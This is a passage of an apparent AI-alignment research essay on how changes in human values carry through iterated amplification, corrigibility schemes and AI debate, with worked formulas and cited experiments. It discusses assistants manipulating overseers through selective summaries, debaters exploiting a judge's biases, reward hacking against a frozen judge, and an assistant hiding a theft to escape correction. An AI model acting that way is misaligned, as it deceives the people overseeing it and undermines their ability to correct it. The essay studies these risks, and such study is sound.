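On the way there, Lₙ = (d/p)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ], which gives 0.10 after five rounds. (If one compares the model with people's judgements at the moment of collection, before the extra round of training, the steady lag is 0.12.)

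The mixed model ends up five rounds behind whether people are changing quickly or slowly, because d/p is the amount they change in 1/p rounds. The frozen model falls further behind for as long as the trend lasts. The trend must stop before the weight reaches 1. When it does, the mixed model closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each round, and half of the original gap in about three rounds, while the frozen model stays where it was.

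A lag of 0.10 affects only some answers. Suppose the assistant recommends the more private of two options whenever the weight on privacy exceeds a threshold that varies by case. After five rounds, the mixed model's weight is 0.65 and people's is 0.75, so the recommendation is outdated only in cases with a threshold between those values. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one case in ten falls in that range.

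More frequent rounds reduce the lag behind slow changes. If people change by c a year and the designers run k rounds a year, the steady lag is c/(kp). In the earlier illustration of cohort replacement, public approval of a practice rose by 0.6 percentage points a year. With p = 0.2, yearly rounds would leave a model three points behind, and monthly rounds would leave it a quarter of a point behind.

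A high p has a drawback, though, because much of the short-term movement in people's answers is noise. If each round's judgements contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the mixed model has standard deviation σ√(p/(2 − p)), which is a third of σ when p = 0.2. Full renewal copies all of it. When people's values are corrupted, mixing in the older assistant spreads the resulting error over more rounds but doesn't reduce the total. Suppose a misleading briefing raises people's answers by 0.30 in a single round. A fully renewed model is off by 0.30 for one round and then recovers. The mixed model with p = 0.2 is off by 0.06, then 0.048, then 0.038, and so on, and these errors also add up to 0.30.

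The value of p depends on how often H accepts what the assistant reports, so designers do not set it directly. H has good reason to accept more as the assistants improve. If p fell to 0.1, the steady lag in the example would double to 0.30. H may come to trust the assistant because it is right about camera prices and error rates, and then also adopt its view of how much privacy matters, although being right about prices is no evidence that it is right about privacy.

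The tree keeps its old layers only if designers never retrain them. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, one model answers questions at every level and keeps training against H′, the model that predicts H's decisions. A lasting change in H would therefore gradually reach every layer, as long as training still included the simpler questions. But H′ learns from a stock of transcripts. If designers add a new batch every round, never delete an old one and weight them all equally, H′ learns an average of all past judgements. In the example, the lag would be 0.09 after five rounds and 0.165 after ten, and it would keep growing at half the rate of the frozen model's lag. Deciding which old transcripts to drop therefore matters as much as collecting new ones. Designers would face the same choice under Mai and colleagues' proposal to realign a human-level model at intervals.

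### What can change a copy of H

In HCH, the imagined limit of amplification, each copy of H exists only long enough to answer one question. A copy's values therefore cannot drift gradually, as a person's might when they get used to face recognition by unlocking a phone with it every day for eighteen months. Nor can a copy live through a relative's kidney failure and come to see transplants differently. Christiano hopes that many short episodes will add up to something like one person thinking for a long time, but he says nobody knows yet whether they will. Wei Dai doubts that they will for values. People learn what they value partly through changes in the brain that they cannot describe, and a system that imitates an hour of someone's answers may not learn to change in that way. If so, amplification would pass on H's values as they were at some date, but not H's way of revising them.

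The copies can still influence each other through the messages they exchange. Suppose one copy asks another for the best argument in favour of cameras at the airport and receives a true account of a lost child whom security staff found within minutes. The first copy now gives safety more weight than before and answers accordingly. In ordinary life the effect might fade by the next morning, but distillation trains the next assistant on the answer, so a temporary change in one copy can become a lasting disposition of the model.

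The depth of the tree can also enlarge a small change in H. Suppose a warning about privacy must pass through five copies of H to reach the top, and each copy passes it on with probability 0.90. The warning then reaches the top 59% of the time. If H comes to care slightly more about privacy and the probability rises to 0.95, the warning reaches the top 77% of the time, so a change of 5 percentage points in H becomes a change of 18 in the system. These figures assume that the copies decide independently. Because they are all the same person, they may instead all pass on a given warning or all drop it, and a small change in H could then switch the whole tree from one to the other.

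One way to protect the copies is to keep their messages short. Christiano proposed breaking tasks into pieces so small that designers could test in advance how H responds to them. He accepted that this leaves "an impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, illustrates the drawback with translation. Good translators know far more than they can put into words, and they can use that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. A translator who sees one word at a time leaves much of it unused, so the reading is overly literal and nobody in the system notices that the sentence was ambiguous.

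Moral intuitions may depend on context in the same way. An Overseer could divide the question about the airport into the equipment's error rate, the time it saves, how long the airport stores the images and whether passengers consent. Each copy might answer its part well, but none would consider a passenger who has to let a machine scan her face because she can't board any other way. If the objection only comes to mind when someone sees all of this together, the tree will approve a system that H would reject.

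One reply is that splitting also removes context that H would not want to rely on, such as whether the passenger in the photograph looks friendly. Another is that the copy at the top can always describe the whole scene to one helper and ask for a reaction, although this requires the kind of long message the designers wanted to avoid. An experiment without any AI could measure how often splitting changes moral verdicts. Some people would judge whole cases, while others would answer the parts and a third group would combine those answers.

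Short messages also protect the individual copies better than they protect the tree as a whole. A harmful argument can be split into pieces that are each harmless to the copy that reads them, and take effect only when the answers are combined. If each copy sees only a fragment, none is well placed to notice the harm.

### Armstrong's objections

So far, the change has started with H or with a message that happened to move one of the copies. Armstrong argues that the procedure would alter values even if H were as steady as anyone could wish. His criticism in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* starts from the assumption that each round preserves alignment, meaning that the new assistant acts in people's interests if the old one did. In his view, alignment holds only for given tasks and powers. A spam filter acts in our interests as long as it cannot influence who sends messages. Let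 T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the set of policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that designers could probably find a process with the property that

if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But amplification is meant to give A[n+1] harder tasks and more options, so A[n+1] has to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which the property above does not cover. In the example, people might have formed their weight of 0.60 on privacy by choosing phones and loyalty cards. If the assistant's next task is to plan a city's camera network, H may have no settled view to copy. Whatever H then decides goes into the training data as if H had always held that value.

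Armstrong adds that an assistant often cannot tell whether a small task is acceptable without knowing the larger plan. For example, an assistant driving someone to an important meeting has to know whether it may run over a pigeon, and the answer is different if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every assistant the whole context would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work.

Armstrong is also concerned about summaries. When a problem is large enough, H cannot read the evidence and has to rely on assistants to summarise it and predict the results of each policy. Their wording can push H towards almost any decision, even if they are truthful, because a selection of true statements can mislead. The assistants don't need to conspire to do this, since they are copies of one model and share its biases. H will end up endorsing choices that they have in effect already made. He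 suggests that there may be no neutral alternative, since every way of summarising could change H's preferences.

The summaries matter more because H has to settle contradictions between values while working, and which value H keeps may depend on which one H remembers at the time. A religious believer who leaves doubt out of the instructions might remove it from everything that later assistants do. Armstrong compares the sequence of rounds to a random walk, in which each step follows imperfect local criteria and nothing directs the sequence towards a good result. With steps of 0.03 in either direction, a random walk is typically about 0.07 from its start after five rounds, compared with 0.15 for a steady rise. But asking H again would not reliably reveal the distance, because H has accepted each step.

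Two further mechanisms could give the walk a direction. If H runs many assistants and stops as soon as one offers a plan that H likes, distillation will favour whatever produces acceptable plans fastest. Armstrong expects a few rounds of this to produce assistants that are very good at manipulating H. The pressure could also come from the Overseer, since an H who distrusts later Overseers might use the assistants to find the phrases most likely to sway them. Armstrong's examples include an H whose own views have shifted a lot during the process and who suspects that a new person at the next level would not make the same shift. This H could act out of conscience and still bring about value lock-in, where AI systems hold people's values close to an earlier state.

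None of this is experimental evidence, and Armstrong says that both mechanisms would be easy to fix. He worries that more flaws would turn up and that nobody could tell when they had found the last one. The argument about tasks is harder to fix, since it follows from what amplification is for. It also shows a limit of the arithmetic above, which assumes that the weight on privacy is a single number that exists before anyone asks for it. If H forms part of that number while answering, "lag" has no exact meaning for that part, because there was no earlier value for the model to fall behind.

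### Learning to be helpful instead of learning values

Armstrong assumed that the assistants learn H's values. Wei Dai, who has many doubts about amplification himself, replied on Christiano's behalf that they should learn corrigibility instead. A corrigible assistant helps its user and leaves the user in control, including over corrections to the system. In the example, it would not need to carry a weight of 0.60 or 0.65 from round to round, because it could ask its current user, who would answer 0.75.

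Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the main argument for this approach. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of the Overseer's values will pass on the distortion. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the Overseer's preferences, even if its own picture of them is imperfect, because it can predict that the Overseer would want the picture to improve. Many slightly wrong starting points would then lead to the same result, and Christiano calls this a basin of attraction. He compares a sequence of such agents to people walking along a ravine rather than a balance beam, because they drift back to the middle after a false step instead of falling.

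He applies this to amplification and writes that corrigibility protects against gradual value drift as the system grows, unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. "Value drift" here means changes in the compound system, not in people.

The formula for lag can express part of the argument. Suppose that in each round the user notices and corrects a share c of the assistant's error about the user's values, while those values change by d. The error then settles at d/c. If the assistant asks often and explains itself well, c might be 0.8, and with d = 0.03 the error settles at about 0.04. So the basin exists as long as c is above zero, but it holds the assistant only near the user's present values. Correction works only for errors the user can notice. If the assistant misjudges something that never comes up in conversation, c is zero for that item and the error grows as it would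 in a frozen model.

Christiano thinks that a system can learn corrigibility without an accurate model of a person's values. Predicting that someone does not want to be lied to, or wants a robot to stop when they press the off button, takes little knowledge of what else they care about. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats this idea of agents that do only what their supervisors would want as a foundation of Christiano's programme that is separate from the amplification algorithms. One can therefore accept the idea and still doubt that amplification is the way to build such agents.

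Armstrong (2018) was not persuaded, and *The limits of corrigibility* gives the example of a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't look through all of them, so the valet can sway the decision by choosing which photos go on top. Putting them in a misleading order would plainly be manipulative. But if the billionaire is becoming senile and partly knows it, he might want the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers inaccurately and too favourably. The valet could then leave control with the man as he is now, as he was, or as he believes he was. Armstrong raises the same problem for someone with strong mood swings. In both cases, "keep the user in control" does not specify which version of the person is the user.

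Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires an AI system to work out what the person truly values, and that corrigibility adds little once it has. He considers whether designers could avoid this requirement by listing forbidden methods, such as threats and slanted information. Such a list would be useless if a system could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a more recent discussion, still presents a robust definition of manipulation as something to look for.

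In a comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah objected that Armstrong judges corrigibility by its results, whereas Christiano's concept also concerns what the system is trying to do. On that view, the valet may mention a charity's administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because low-cost charities are easier for the valet to compare. Christiano suggested a related test, in which the user asks what the system is trying to achieve in a conversation and then asks follow-up questions. A system that hides its aim would have to keep a growing set of lies consistent. The test addresses deceit, but Armstrong answered that a system could steer a person with only true replies.

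When Wei Dai pressed Christiano on which user the system should obey, Christiano chose the current one, because only that choice creates a basin of attraction. If the system were loyal to the original user and then convinced that person of something false, nothing would pull it back to the original belief. By this reasoning, the senile billionaire's valet should obey the billionaire as he is now. It also means that a corrigible system follows every kind of change in the user's values, because reasoned revision, value drift and corruption all alter what the current user wants. Wei Dai objected that the basin would then move, and that the AI system itself could move it. Christiano agreed, and said the system should influence the user's values only in the way the user wants.

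### The overseer and the user

In a later discussion, Christiano separated two roles that humans play in amplification. The overseer trains the system to reason helpfully, because no one can yet write down what helpful reasoning is. The user is the person whose wishes the finished system serves. Wei Dai welcomed the distinction but objected that the argument for the basin seemed to involve only one human, who trains the system, corrects it and supplies the preferences. Christiano answered that the overseer and the user need not be the same person, and that he usually imagines them as something like a Google engineer and a visitor to google.com.

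The overseer trains the system on questions such as "What should the agent do to be corrigible to Alice, the customer it is working for?" The answer depends on Alice, but the overseer decides what counts as a good one. Christiano says he normally imagines training continuing online while the system is in use, so that the questions in training and in use come from the same distribution. In the terms used above, this makes the overseer's idea of helpfulness a renewed source, at least as long as the company keeps paying people to supply it.

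We can test how this affects the inheritance of values by changing one person at a time. Suppose Alice's weight on privacy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while the overseers' standards stay the same. If the assistant asks her before sharing her data, it follows her new preference immediately, so the earlier calculation of lag doesn't apply to that decision. Now suppose Alice stays the same, but the overseers come to think that frequent questions annoy people. They approve less often of the assistant asking for permission, and the next assistant shares Alice's location without asking. This changes how much privacy Alice and every other customer experience, even though their views on privacy haven't changed.

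The overseer's standards can also fail to change when they should. Assistants might have learned what counts as helpful when hardly anyone objected to sharing their location, and so treat the matter as too trivial to raise. Alice's new concern then never enters the system, because the assistant has no reason to ask. The overseer's idea of helpfulness determines which of the user's values the system consults, and that idea lags by the same d/p as any other judgement that assistants learn over several rounds.

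A corrigible assistant therefore avoids inheriting changes in values on questions that it puts to the user. On everything else, such as when to ask, which alternatives to mention and what counts as interference, it inherits changes in the overseer's views. This is still an improvement, because people probably disagree less about whether an assistant should lie to them than about how much privacy matters, and their views on lying may also change more slowly. But this is a guess, and the surveys and kidney studies did not cover helpfulness.

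Christiano expects some of this. He writes that the resulting agent will probably be imperfectly corrigible because Google's engineers have imperfect motives, and he compares this to people's relationships with other technologies. Wei Dai objected to the word "corrigible", which originally described an agent that does not resist its operators' attempts to modify or halt it. If Alice asks the company's assistant how to hack into a bank, it will refuse, and it will not let her modify or halt the underlying model. He suggested calling it helpful to the extent that company policy allows. Company policy is also a human judgement, and it can change quickly for reasons unrelated to what the overseers or users believe.

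Another option is to specify corrigibility in advance. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five separate goals in a strict order of priority, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. In order, the goals are deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a formal off-switch game. The agent would not pick up shifts in an overseer's idea of deference, because it would not learn that idea from them. But its designers would have built in their own judgement of what counts as deference or low impact, and that judgement could go out of date.

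### Can a system learn corrigibility from people?

The reply to Armstrong also assumes that assistants can learn to be helpful from H and stay helpful through many rounds. When Wei Dai presented Christiano's case, he warned that its main attraction, that corrigibility is easier to learn than values and more tolerant of mistakes, "may well be a mirage". He also noted that H has to be trying to be corrigible; if H were a fanatic, the assistants would learn something other than corrigibility.

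*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* extends the comparison with translation. To be helpful, a person forms an understanding of the user, works out what the request means, and weighs it against the user's morals and the need to leave the user in control. People do most of this without being able to explain how. If the designers split the work into small pieces, the tree loses this unspoken knowledge and takes requests too literally. If they allow large pieces, a message may corrupt a person before the assistant learns from them.

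A sufficiently amplified system could instead learn about helpfulness from books, recordings or other people. Wei Dai sees the same dilemma there, since the system would have to show those other people either large or small pieces. He also asks why designers would then need amplification, when they could apply machine learning to those sources directly. Learning from these sources would also bring in values from the time each one was produced. Older books describe how people thought one should treat an employer or a patient, and some of that advice would strike a present-day user as servile or patronising.

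Wei Dai gives the example of an assistant that, when asked to make money, breaks into his bank without a trace because it does not know that he considers this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which he expects designers can avoid. He would call the system incorrigible only if it had hidden the theft to escape correction. By this definition, an assistant that acts on a user's outdated values has made a mistake but can still be fully corrigible. Christiano relies on the user finding out and objecting, and on the assistant then changing its behaviour. That may be enough for a shared location or a badly chosen holiday, but it does not help with actions that nobody can undo.

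How H phrases the sub-questions also affects how the system treats old information about values. Christiano advises against asking "What behavior is best according to values {V}?", where V is the system's estimate of what the user wants. A system that optimises for V has no reason to check whether V is still right. He suggests that H instead ask what to do given that V is the best guess about the user's values. The system then has reason to consult the user again when the guess is old or the stakes are high. For example, if the stored weight is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.70, a system asked the first question would share the data, whereas one asked the second has grounds to ask Alice first.

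This depends on the system recognising when its guess is out of date. Wei Dai doubts that an H who improvises a way of learning values would know where that method fails. He also fears that the method could get worse over many rounds, or improve too slowly, without anybody noticing. Christiano thinks that a system good enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence in the short run would probably also cope in the long run. But he grants that amplification might lead to a world in which moral progress lags behind other kinds of progress because nobody has managed to automate it.

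There is little evidence to decide between them. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, said in an interview recorded in October 2025 and published by Wilbin that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. A useful experiment on amplification would use real people as both overseers and users. Researchers could change the overseers' instructions while keeping the users the same, then change the users while keeping the overseers the same, and count how many rounds each change took to show up in the assistant's answers.

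## Does debate pass on changes in its judges?

Debate can pass on a change in its judge's values immediately, whereas amplification passes on a change in its Overseer's values slowly, because each new assistant still draws on older ones. If a living person judges every debate, a change in that person's priorities can reverse the next verdict, even if the debaters make the same arguments and every statement in them is true. The change takes effect later, or not at all, if a trained model has replaced the judge or if the debaters trained against a judge with older views.

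### The same facts, a different verdict

In an invented example, a city is choosing between two plans for cameras in its railway stations. Plan X scores 0.8 on privacy and 0.3 on safety. Plan Y scores 0.4 on privacy and 0.9 on safety. Both debaters accept these scores. A judge who gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 reaches

X: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

Y: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55

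and picks X. A judge who weights the two equally gets 0.55 for X and 0.65 for Y, and picks Y. The two judges could be the same person two years apart, and neither has misread the debate.

If w is the weight on privacy and 1 − w the weight on safety, X's lead over Y is

(0.3 + 0.5w) − (0.9 − 0.5w) = w − 0.6,

so the verdict switches at w = 0.6. A fall from 0.70 to 0.61 leaves it unchanged, and a further fall to 0.59 reverses it. Because debate reports only a winner, it hides some changes in the judge and makes others look larger than they are. It also passes on noise. A judge whose weight averages 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.05 from day to day, would pick Y about a third of the time without any lasting change in her values.

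Now suppose Y's debater proves that the operator deletes all images within an hour, which raises Y's privacy score to 0.6. Y then scores 0.69 with the first judge and 0.75 with the second, and both choose it. On factual questions, such as how long the operator keeps images, debate aims at an answer that does not depend on the judge's values. But how much privacy should count is a question of value, and two careful judges may never agree on it. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect some disagreements about good and bad to persist between people and cultures even after everyone has had all the knowledge and time they need. They cite a suggestion by Graham and colleagues that political views differ because people put different weights on the same basic moral considerations, which is how the two judges differ. When an answer depends on such a disagreement, they would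 have the AI system choose something reasonable on either view, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. If a debate only names a winner, its result does not show whether the answer depended on such a disagreement.

Debaters can also argue about the weights. One might remind the judge that she complained when her employer put cameras in the staff room. If she then gives privacy more weight and stands by her reason, she has made a reasoned revision during the debate. But a debater trained only to win has just as much incentive to use an argument that she would reject if she saw how it worked on her.

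### Debaters and judge models trained on an earlier judge

Debaters train by trying to win, so they learn what persuades a particular judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer defending positions that suited the judge's persona over ones that matched their own beliefs, as measured before the debates.

In the camera example, debaters trained against the first judge would learn that privacy settles most cases, and would argue mostly about privacy. If the second judge reads their debate, she gives Y 0.6 on safety instead of 0.9, because neither side says much about safety. Y then scores 0.50 overall and X scores 0.55, so she picks X, as the first judge did. The verdict stays the same despite the change in values because the debate left out safety information she now needs.

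Y's debater would gain by talking about safety, and a skilled one would do so if it knew the judge's priorities had changed. Irving and Askell describe an informal trial with human debaters in which the honest debater did not realise that the judge had misunderstood the question, and the liar won. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions throughout. This could also help a judge whose priorities have changed, since she could ask which plan is safer.

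The problem is worse when a reward predictor stands in for the judge, because a predictor trained on the first judge will keep choosing X until somebody retrains it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple rules to individual judges' decisions in criminal justice. Rules fitted to one judge predicted other judges' decisions much less well, and one pair of judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. This is only a rough guide to how badly an outdated predictor would fit, because one person's views at two dates probably differ less than two judges' views do.

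Irving and colleagues proposed checking the predictor by showing the same debate to it and a person. This check can fail if the debaters are outdated. In the example, the predictor picks X because it has the old weights, and the person picks X because the debate barely mentions safety. Their agreement looks like evidence that the predictor is still accurate. To discover that it isn't, designers would have to let the person question the debaters, or train new debaters against the person's current judgement.

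*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what happens when debaters train for a long time against a judge that never changes. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) In its experiments, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen model as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions and the judge rewarded the ones it accepted. Rewards soon rose while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts then stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the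 correct answers.

An opponent can therefore protect a fixed judge to some extent. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

The correct answers in mathematics do not change, so an opponent can hope to expose any false step. An outdated weighting of values is harder to expose, because it is part of how the judge decides and neither debater has to defend it. If the judge were instructed to follow people's present values, a debater could cite a recent survey, which would make the question of value partly a question of fact. Under the usual instruction to reward the most useful true statement, the frozen judge will keep rewarding arguments that appeal to its old priorities.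 Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which developers most need methods like debate, but their experiment could not include any such tasks because it needed answers they could check.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. It can help a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone reveals her bias, or a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look, decide better than she would alone. But a judge who likes hearing her bias confirmed rewards debaters for confirming it, and the debates become more biased than she was.

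One of Irving and Askell's examples comes from a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only whether the name sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest that a few steps of debate might help, because an argument for rejecting a candidate based on their name would look plainly racist and put off at least some judges. The same debate would do harm if the judge found such arguments appealing.

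If this picture is right, debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with those below it. Irving and Askell stress that "the threshold model is only intuition". The range of ability between where debate fails and where it works could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also leave open which side of the threshold most people are on.

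The amplifier account concerns the judge's ability, which a change in values need not affect. Someone whose weight on privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.5 is no worse at spotting a false statistic, so the account does not imply that debate will exaggerate such a change. It applies more directly to value corruption. If propaganda has made a judge more willing to believe bad things about a group, she has become worse at judging claims about that group. Debaters trained on her verdicts would learn to make damaging claims about it, and the system would end up more prejudiced than she is.

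### Experiments with judges who start from different beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on judges with opposed views of COVID-19. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates; half of the 68 held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Each judge read a claim that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judge decided whether the claim was true and rated their confidence. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds and took questions from the judge, and the judge answered again afterwards. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time. The analysis covers 448 sessions of each kind.

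Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate. The abstract's larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2%, is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it is there because consultancy lowered their accuracy. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

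Debate was less effective against errors that judges held firmly. Judges who were wrong at first switched to the right answer 61.5% of the time if they were not very confident, but only 33.3% of the time if their confidence was above 70 out of 100. The study is also a weaker test of opposed starting points than it appears. Before any debate, mainstream judges assessed 64.2% of the claims correctly and sceptical judges 62.0%, so their general outlook made little difference to their accuracy on these questions.

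In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose questions on which general beliefs should matter more. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, and about half began with the false general belief. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

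Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges and implanted a true or false general belief through the model's instructions. The table compares some results from both studies.

| Judges | Claims | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with mainstream views | COVID-19 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| People with sceptical views | COVID-19 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| People, about half with a false general belief | Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
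| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true belief | Science and technology | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | Science and technology | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, given a false belief | Science and technology | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | Science and technology | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The 16-point gain for human judges is statistically significant, but it may overstate the effect. These judges were right only 41.3% of the time at the start, compared with 50 to 52% for participants in the other four conditions, so some of the rise could be a return to a more normal level. To test whether debate had changed a general belief or only one answer, Carro and colleagues showed another group a debate on one question and then asked a different question on the same subject. That group was right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues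 take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, although the interval includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved as the amplifier account predicts. Debate made it slightly more accurate when it started from a true belief and less accurate when it started from a false one. The effect was similar in panels of three copies, where accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% for true beliefs and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% for false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth when it started from a false belief, but it was still wrong about 80% of the time. Implanted beliefs are also a poor substitute for human ones, because a model instructed to hold a belief may keep it because it was told to, however good the arguments against it.

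The results without implanted beliefs make it hard to locate a threshold. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level but fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be due to chance. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, while people who began below 50% improved. Whether debate helps a judge evidently doesn't depend only on how many answers the judge already knows. Irving and Askell draw a similar distinction between knowing a subject and being able to assess arguments about it. This distinction means a designer cannot pick good judges by testing their knowledge.

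Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate their human judges, by giving it each judge's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. With debate, these personalised models were right more often than the people were (78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not). But they gave the same answer as the person they were imitating only 66.1% of the time, no more often than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on about 61% of claims. So the personalised models mostly agreed with the people because both were often right. On a question of value, where there is no right answer for both to reach, such a model might be a poor guide to what the person thinks now or thought before.

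Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges, following up proposals to use juries against debaters who exploit one judge's errors. Majority voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 43.1% to 62.5%, and letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not raise it further. On questions of value, however, majority voting can enlarge a change in the population's views. If 45% of people would choose plan Y, panels of seven whose members are drawn at random and vote independently will choose Y by majority 39% of the time. If support for Y rises to 55%, they will choose it 61% of the time, so a change of 10 points among people becomes a change of 22 points in the verdicts.

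None of these experiments changed the judges' values or followed the judges over time, partly because of how researchers test debate. Irving and Askell list known true answers as the first requirement for a useful task, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the honest side won. This requirement favours questions on which the judge's values ought to make no difference. To study value change, researchers could drop it and look for consistency instead. They could have people judge debates about cameras or kidneys before and after their priorities changed, using some debaters trained on their earlier verdicts and some trained on their later ones. If a person's new verdicts depended on which debaters argued, the difference would measure how much the debaters still reflect that person's earlier priorities.

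### Arguments that more people accept

Research on public opinion suggests where repeated argument might take people's values. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) bases its forecasts on moral argument theory. According to this theory, positions gain support when people can justify them with kinds of argument that almost everyone accepts, such as those about harm, fairness and liberty. Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity carry weight mainly with conservatives. A position that is easier to defend with the first group of arguments has an "argument advantage". People who accept only those arguments move towards it, and conservatives then hear it defended more often and begin to follow.

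To measure the advantage, the researchers asked people a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and gave them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants ticked the arguments that supported their own answer and those that they thought the other side would use. For an opinion M,

AA(M) = average of (share ticking an argument for M − share ticking it for the opposite of M),

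taken over the widely accepted arguments. The score runs from −1 to 1. It was much the same whether the participants were young or old, and whether they agreed with M or not.

The forecast for the share y of people who hold the opinion is

logit(yₜ) = logit(yₜ₋₁) + α + β × AA,

where logit(y) = ln[y/(1 − y)] keeps the share between 0 and 100%. The researchers estimated α and β from past trends on many issues together. Using the General Social Survey up to 2010, they then predicted the popularity of 63 opinions in 2018. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.5 percentage points. Extending each opinion's own trend gave an error of 5.3 points, and assuming no change gave 6.7.

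Strimling and colleagues then ran a harder test, registering forecasts before the next survey results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey and moved it online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. For the 60 opinions it covered, the theory's typical error was about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and the theory's forecasts were no better than extending past trends. The theory predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the opinions. The figure rises to 76% without 14 opinions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, but the researchers chose to exclude them after seeing the results.

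*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies. Argument advantage correlated with the rate of change at 0.63. The view that homosexuality can be justified had the highest score, and the odds of someone holding it grew by a factor of 1.9 per decade, enough to raise support from 40% to 56%. The clearest failed prediction was that support for equal rights for immigrants would grow, when in fact it fell.

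These surveys use a new sample each time, so cohort replacement could account for part of the trend, as Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest. Experiments that expose people to moral arguments directly have had mixed results, as Strimling and colleagues acknowledge. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* used nine issues in its experiment because the expected effect of a brief argument on any one of them was small.

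If the theory is right, one can infer that debate would speed up this kind of change, although none of these studies tested it on debate judges. In the model that Strimling and colleagues use, d is the chance that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion in a given period, s is the chance that a persuasive argument changes their mind, and q is the share of liberals. If l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the argument advantage, then

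cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = d s q (lₜ − cₜ).

The equation for liberals also has d as a factor, so people who hear twice as many arguments change at twice the rate, in the same direction. Someone who judges debates every day hears far more arguments than most people.

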